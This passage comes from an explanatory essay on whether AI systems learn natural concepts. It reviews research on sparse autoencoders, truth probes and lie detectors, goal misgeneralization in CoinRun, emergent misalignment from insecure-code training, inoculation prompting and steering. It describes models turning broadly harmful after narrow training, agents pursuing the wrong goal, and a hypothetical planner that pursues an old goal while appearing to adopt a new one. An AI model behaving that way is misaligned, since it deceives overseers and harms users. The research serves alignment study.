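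They checked that the "short" feature was doing this. It pointed only about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main feature did, but it responded about five times as strongly to "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off made the model much less likely to name S as the first letter. When they first removed the part pointing in the "starts with S" direction, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

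Absorption happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using few features. The word "short" always begins with S, so the autoencoder can use one feature for both the word and its first letter instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features. When these appeared independently, an autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When one appeared only together with another, the autoencoder's more general feature failed to activate whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

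If a forestry agency used such a feature to find an AI's concept of a tree, the feature might respond to pines and willows but not to oaks, because a separate "oak" feature had absorbed the general one. The AI could still count oaks as trees. A simple classifier that Chanin and colleagues trained on labelled words identified first letters more accurately than the autoencoder features did, and it recognised some words that the "starts with S" feature missed. So the network represented first letters more cleanly than the autoencoder features suggested.

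### The network or the tool

Paulo and Belrose trained all their autoencoders on the same network, so the differences between the features each one learned must have come from the autoencoders. Those differences might still be evidence about the network, because autoencoders have more room to differ if the network doesn't divide into concepts in one natural way.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, investigated this with 96 autoencoders for GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves 38% in between. The results depended heavily on the design of the autoencoder:

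| Design | Average active features | Variation in activations reproduced | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on active features | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained to work with several values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Separate learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Since the network was the same each time, the design of the tool must explain much of the instability. But the most stable design also reproduced the least, so it may be stable partly because it leaves out the harder cases. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK design, but that share levelled off at about 8%.

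Unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing four times as many of them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation, while stable features were more likely to involve phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings.

The stable features depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same method to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. A language model could still write convincing descriptions of many features from the random network, so a sensible description is poor evidence that a feature reflects a real concept.

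They also found that unstable features tend to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, even though the individual features differ. The autoencoders seem to find the same region but divide it up differently. Similarly, the gear's ω and T contain the same information as ω · T and ω / T.

Unstable features in these regions could come from a continuum of concepts or from distinct concepts packed close together. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated the second possibility in an artificial test. They built activations from 100 distinct features they had chosen. Eighty pointed in varied directions in a 32-dimensional space, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not cover every unstable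 feature in a real model.

Researchers could test directly whether two concepts are separate, without a dictionary of features, by showing a vision model a series of pictures in which a cup gradually widens into a bowl and recording its activations at each step. The activations should change slowly, jump, and then change slowly again if "cup" and "bowl" are separate concepts for the network, but should show no jump if the concepts shade into each other. Researchers would need the activations because a network forced to choose between two words must switch at some point, even if the underlying change is smooth. Repeating the test on separately trained networks would show whether the jump occurs at the same point in each.

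### How many versions of a concept people hold

Researchers have already run versions of the cup test on people. The linguist William Labov found that people put the boundary between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and disagreed most about unusual shapes. More recently, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) estimated how many versions of ordinary concepts people hold.

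They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one an animal or an American politician to think about. Someone given "finch" might be asked whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most answers were not careless guesses. The researchers then used a statistical model to group people with similar patterns of answers. The model kept the number of groups small unless the answers gave good evidence for another.

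In samples of up to 100 people, it found between 5 and 13 versions of each animal concept and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more versions exist in the wider population, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. In its basic form, the estimate is

S + ((n − 1)/n) · a² / (2b)

where n is the number of people, S is the number of groups found, a is the number of groups with one member and b is the number with two. For example, if 100 people form 10 groups, of which four have one member and two have two, the estimate is about 14. Many groups with only one member suggest that a larger sample would reveal more. Marti and colleagues conclude that at least 10 to 30 versions exist even for common nouns.

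They also asked people to guess how many others out of 100 would give the same answer, and people expected more agreement than there was. This weakens Wentworth's argument from word learning, because people who understand each other well enough to talk may wrongly assume they share exactly the same concept.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts, and they take the average to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose one of two answers, the chance that two random people agree is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%. A figure of 33% must therefore measure something other than simple agreement, so the average should be read with caution. The estimates of the number of groups come from a separate calculation, so this problem doesn't directly undermine them.

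The groups don't prove that there are gaps between concepts either, because the statistical model sorts people into groups even if their concepts vary smoothly, much as a sparse autoencoder always returns separate features. People with different ideas about which animals resemble a finch may also agree perfectly about which birds are finches. That agreement would be enough for someone who wanted an AI to count finches, but not for someone who wanted it to protect the animals most like finches.

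There is much less evidence of this kind about moral concepts. Marti and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's moral concepts and language varied with their politics, and others in which philosophers understood "knowledge" differently from other people. They didn't count how many versions of "fairness", "harm" or "freedom" people hold. Their closest evidence is that people held more versions of concepts of politicians than of concepts of animals, which suggests that concepts vary more when political opinions affect them.

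### Which kinds of concept have gaps

The case that concepts are separate is strongest where nothing in the world falls between them. Cats and dogs are easy to tell apart partly because no animals exist halfway between them. Physical quantities such as speed and temperature can always be combined into mixed quantities, but a mind has good practical reasons to settle very close to the simple ones. In both cases, a rough indication should usually be enough to pick out the right concept.

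Cups and bowls are closer to a continuum, because a potter can make a dish of any width. People draw the line between them to suit their purposes. The US Supreme Court, for instance, once ruled that a tomato was a vegetable for tax purposes because people ordinarily called it one, even though botanists class it as a fruit. An AI that put such a line in a slightly different place would rarely do much harm, and people could tell it where the line should go in the cases that mattered.

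The evidence from networks is mostly about features for words, spelling and familiar things such as Einstein or computer code. Many of these features recur from run to run, especially the ones the network relies on most. But none of the sparse autoencoder experiments measured the distance between rival concepts of what people want, so they provide almost no evidence about the case that matters most to Steiner's argument.

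Human values seem more like the potter's dishes than like cats and dogs. Wentworth's reader thought justice might have a natural core in game theory, the study of how agents with different interests should act, but expected the human concept to depend on social instincts too. Evolution produced these instincts through a long series of accidents, so the reader doubted they were one of a few natural alternatives. Even if "freedom" and "safety" are each fairly distinct, nothing in the world limits people to a few ways of weighing them against each other.

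## Whether training and steering pick out the intended concept

It is hard to test whether a method points an AI at human values, because people don't agree on which version of them is right. Most experiments have used simpler targets, such as true statements, a coin in a video game or a piece of cheese in a maze. Even these are easy to confuse with other concepts. A true statement, for example, is usually also what most people believe and what an obedient assistant would say. A method that confuses truth with either of these is unlikely to do better with values, but telling them apart doesn't show that it would work for values, which are a harder target.

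### Looking for truth without labels

Labels can teach an AI to predict people's judgements instead of the truth, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They give a language model a question such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". A probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, turns each version into a probability of being true, p₁ for "Yes" and p₂ for "No". Training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

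[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, because probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01. The probe is trained without labels for which answers are correct.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. Probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but its probe was still 83.8% accurate. This was encouraging for anyone hoping to find a natural concept by its structure alone.

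The rule turned out to fit far too many things. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe that sets p₁ = h and p₂ = 1 − h scores

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

For 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 ways to assign the ones and zeros, and all of them get a perfect score. A simple probe can't represent most of these assignments, but among those it can, the true one scores no higher than the rest.

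Farquhar and colleagues gave a language model film reviews and trained probes, without labels, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Probes trained with labels still worked well, so the information about the reviews had not disappeared.

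In a more realistic version, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers point out that these probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word in the answer. That explanation fits less well with another experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The prompts showed her classifying other texts by topic, always correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give about a new company. Two other methods that use no labels mostly gave the right answer.

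Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. This is a testable form of Steiner's objection. Labelled questions on which these groups disagree could rule out most of the rival features, but only where people know the answers.

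### What truth probes respond to

Researchers who use labels usually train a probe on simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and then test it on other kinds of text. They disagree about how well these probes carry over. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they work well on logical variations and question answering, at least in capable models. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models and found that common methods did not produce a truth direction that worked reliably across settings. They also found a separate signal for statements that are neither true nor false.

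Whether a probe picks out the intended concept depends partly on which layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on statements without "not" got almost all the negated ones wrong, treating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, for example. The probe seems to have found something like "this city and this country belong together", which matches truth only when the statement doesn't contain "not". In the middle layers, the probes handled both kinds of statement. Directions for the truth of arithmetic appeared only in later layers.

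It is harder to rule out that the concept picked out is what people commonly say, rather than what is true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why learning to predict text would produce a concept of truth at all. False statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a set of news articles they analysed, two statements from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

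Researchers trained a very small model on pairs of facts, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. Either both facts were correct or both were random. The model learned to separate true sequences from false ones along a single direction, even though nothing in the training mentioned truth. But "true" in this artificial setup means whatever usually appears with the subject. If most of the training text said that people use only 10% of their brains, the same process would put that claim on the true side. A large model could still learn to distinguish common claims from true ones if other text explained the mistake.

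Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested false statements that people once believed, such as that a substance called the aether carries light. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters who would have accepted these claims, including Darwin. On a probe's scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the old beliefs' scores by only 0.05. When challenged on one of these claims, the model stood by it 14% of the time. So the probe's scores didn't simply follow the characters' opinions.

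However, the old beliefs scored 0.43 after training, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the characters would also have accepted. The old beliefs must already have scored nearly 0.4 before the role-play training, so the probe places beliefs that were once common almost halfway between false and true. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may partly measure how coherent or likely a statement is.

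Training can also change which statements a model represents as true. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports that repeated exposure to plausible falsehoods can overwrite a model's representation of a fact, often abruptly. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts in a model, and an ordinary truth probe then classified many of them as true. Probes trained specifically to distinguish the implanted facts from real ones could still do so, except for the most plausible ones. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) argues that truth probes may measure a model's own belief, which can be wrong. An AI aimed at "truth" in that sense would inherit the errors of its training data.

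### Truth and obedience

The most direct comparison of truth with its rivals comes from von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They collected existing probes for truth, lies and deception, and built tests in which the true answer and the rival always point in opposite directions:

- **Playing a character:** instructions tell the model to be, for example, a flat-earther, and the probe has to recognise true and false answers that follow.
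- **Likelihood:** earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the model is more likely to give a wrong answer next.
- **Private belief:** the model plays someone who believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Obedience:** instructions ask for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to prefer "(13)" to "[11]".

The scores below are for Llama 3.3 70B. Each is the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

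| What the researchers trained the probe on | Playing a character | Likelihood | Private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Scientific facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
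| Simple statements, plus questions that the model has orders to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes did worse than guessing on the obedience test. The exception scored 0.956 but got the private-belief test completely backwards. An honest answer is usually also an obedient one, so most of the training data did not separate honesty from obedience. The largest dataset in the table produced the worst score on the obedience test, which illustrates that more examples of the same kind don't help.

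The last row shows the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They added examples in which the obedient answer is false, and the probe then passed every test. Its success on obedience and likelihood is unsurprising, since they designed the examples to rule out those concepts. But the probe was also perfect on the test of private beliefs, which the examples didn't involve. This is good evidence that the model represents truth separately from several closely related concepts, as the natural abstractions hypothesis predicts.

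It also supports Steiner's advice to be careful, because the researchers had to think of obedience before they could rule it out, and there are probably other competing concepts still to find. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on likelihood, private belief and obedience but scored only 0.171 when the model played a character, so something else must have caused its errors there.

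A model may also represent truth in several ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

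A probe trained on all the cases together worked on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions for truth coexist with directions that work only for one or a few kinds of truth. Steiner describes human values in a similar way, with several versions that agree on familiar cases. Developers can also unintentionally make the versions of a concept differ more. In Llama's 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on the flattering answers before the model was trained to be a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards.

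### A coin at the end of the level

Finding a truth direction shows that a model has a concept, but training must also make the system pursue the right one. Training failed to do this in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the enemies skilfully but often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

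"Get the coin" and "get to the end" earn exactly the same reward when the coin is at the end. In the earlier calculation, e is therefore zero for the rival goal, so more levels of the same kind can't rule it out. The agent in a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained on 100,000 different levels, none of which could distinguish the two goals.

A small change corrected this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed the coin at random in the last fifth of each level during training. The agent then went for the coin wherever it appeared, including in parts of the level where it had never seen one. Running to the wall no longer reliably earned the reward, so training favoured the intended goal. This variation is easy to design once you know that the rival goal is reaching the end of the level, but the training scores alone gave no sign of a problem.

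*CoinRun* also describes a method that doesn't need rewards on the new levels. Its agent kept learning on levels with the coin in other places, without any reward information there, and its developers report that it learned to go for the coin. The method would be useful more widely, because people often notice that a situation is new before they know how to label it.

The CoinRun agents learned from scratch in one game, so "coin" may have been no more natural to them than "right-hand wall". A language model already has a concept of a coin, and a developer can refer to it by name. CoinRun is therefore strong evidence that an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong target, but weak evidence about how often this would happen in a system that starts with human concepts.

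### Insecure code

Language models also generalise in ways that developers don't expect. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on programming answers that contained security flaws. Beyond the obvious lesson of writing insecure code, the models began to behave in toxic and harmful ways on general questions unrelated to programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was clearest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

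The code in the educational version was insecure too, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. A calculation shows how this difference could affect what a model learns. Suppose the odds are initially a million to one against the assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half its programs, while a well-meaning one would make such a mistake in one program out of 100. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. Four of them multiply the odds by 50⁴, or 6.25 million, which makes them about 6 to 1 in favor of malice.

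If a teacher asks for flawed code to show a class, both kinds of assistant would provide it every time. Each example therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and even thousands of them are no evidence about the assistant's character.

Networks don't carry out this calculation exactly, and it leaves out an assistant that is careless about code but otherwise well behaved, which would explain the flawed programs just as well. Narrow explanations may still account for most of what the models do. Sturgeon and colleagues examined three models that had been similarly trained on bad medical advice, two of which they had trained themselves. Between 6% and 12.6% of the models' answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned, compared with none before that training, so the broad concept affected behaviour on unrelated topics but didn't dominate it.

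Sturgeon and colleagues also looked for changes inside these models. In Llama 3.3 70B, false statements that denied or defended historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from false to true on the probe's scale, compared with 0.05 for old beliefs after the role-play training. When challenged, the model stood by false statements 56% of the time, but ordinary true ones only 35% of the time. The researchers suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while this kind of training partly changes the model's view of the world.

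The direction that best separated true statements from false ones had also changed. Its cosine similarity to the original was about 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. A more intensive method of training a model to play a character changed the direction more, to a similarity of 0.40, but moved false statements less. The angle alone is therefore a poor measure of how deeply training has changed a model. Still, these changes suggest that anyone who uses a direction to identify true statements should recheck it after further training.

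### One sentence of context

Developers can use the same sensitivity to context to keep a model from learning unwanted lessons. In inoculation prompting, they train the model with an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. For the insecure code, the instruction might be "Write code with a security flaw."

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses harmless traits to test whether a model can learn one trait from its training replies without learning another. It splits 3,372 instructions into halves for training and testing. In one case, the training replies were both playful and brief, and the aim was to teach only the playfulness. The prompts asked for brief replies during training but not in the test. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training and learned almost none of the brevity. But the method can overshoot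 if the instruction draws out more of a trait than the training replies contain.

A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the instruction works by reducing how much the model has to change. Suppose that asking for brevity raises the probability of a brief reply from 0.2 to 0.95. If the correction from each example is proportional to 1 − p, it shrinks by a factor of 16, from 0.8 to 0.05. The model can then fit the training replies without becoming brief in general.

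Only instructions with a suitable meaning had this effect, so adding extra words isn't enough. The unwanted trait also leaked through occasionally. Models trained on data that normally causes emergent misalignment still gave misaligned answers, though very rarely, and the researchers found that leakage might be greater in some contexts. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, and don't know whether the method would work with reinforcement learning.

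These experiments support both Wentworth and Steiner. Insecure programs contain no lessons about history or how to treat people, so the broad misbehaviour must draw on something the models had already learned. That fits Wentworth's expectation that training can connect an existing concept to behaviour much more easily than it can build a new one. But models trained on the same programs learned different things depending on the programs' stated purpose. This supports Steiner's warning about definitions by example, because the examples didn't determine which concept the models would learn.

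Adding a sentence of context can take much less work than collecting the thousands of extra labels that a close rival might require. It can even separate two traits that occur together in every training example, such as playfulness and brevity, which more examples of the same kind can't do. However, developers have to know which trait they don't want and be able to describe it. "Don't learn what the raters would approve of" may be harder to turn into an effective instruction than "Be brief", especially if the developers haven't noticed where their raters go wrong.

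### Moving the cheese

If researchers can find the right place to edit a network, they don't have to work out what the training examples teach it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a well-known early demonstration, studied a small network that moves a mouse through a maze to find cheese. It identified 11 channels, or grids of numbers inside the network, that seemed to track where the cheese was. By changing these numbers, the researchers could send the mouse towards a square of their choice.

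The researchers measured success by how likely the mouse was to follow the path to the chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still. This means the network had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found, and these would have kept responding to the cheese's real position.

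The experiment supports part of the case for retargeting, since a trained network represented its target in a form that people could find and change, even though nobody had designed it to have such a setting. But the edit arguably gave the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was rather than a new goal. The channels could also hold only a position in a maze. Retargeting a general system would require a setting that can hold any goal the system can represent, such as "healthy trees" or "what the user intends".

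The missing mechanisms would also matter more in a capable planner. A mouse still slightly attracted to the cheese may wander off the path, but a planner that keeps part of its old goal could find ways to serve that goal while appearing to pursue the new one.

### Steering a language model by concept

Steering applies the same idea to language models. If x is a list of activations and v is the direction for a concept, researchers replace x with

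x + α · v

where α sets the strength. Features from sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a ready-made dictionary of directions for this purpose.

*AxBench* (2025) tests whether steering can make a model's reply to an instruction include a chosen concept. Even simple methods did better than sparse autoencoders, so having a long list of separate features didn't give researchers an especially good way to control the model.

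In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised method to select and label the features of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders then came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Useful features were therefore already in the dictionary, and much of the earlier difficulty may have been in choosing among them. This approach still needs supervision, but uses it to pick the right feature and describe it correctly instead of to change the model.

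Jørgensen and Hansen also report that features needn't be very sparse to steer well. This weakens one reason to expect the tidiest list of concepts to be the most useful for control.

The direction that best detects a concept may not be the best one for steering. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along truth directions specific to one kind of statement, it became more confident in correct answers. The general direction, which detected truth across all their tests, made the model's performance slightly worse. They suggest that the model may represent truth in general without using that representation to decide what to write. If so, researchers trying to retarget a system could identify the intended concept correctly and still find that editing it has little effect on what the system does.

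Current steering is even further from retargeting than the maze experiment in one respect, because the benchmarks measure what a reply contains rather than what the model is trying to achieve. Suppose the forestry agency finds a direction that makes a model mention trees in every answer. The direction could represent the word "tree", forests as a topic, or concern about whether trees survive, and all three would score well on a test for mentions of trees. To tell them apart, the agency would need a task where the model could protect a forest without mentioning it, or praise the forest while selling its timber.
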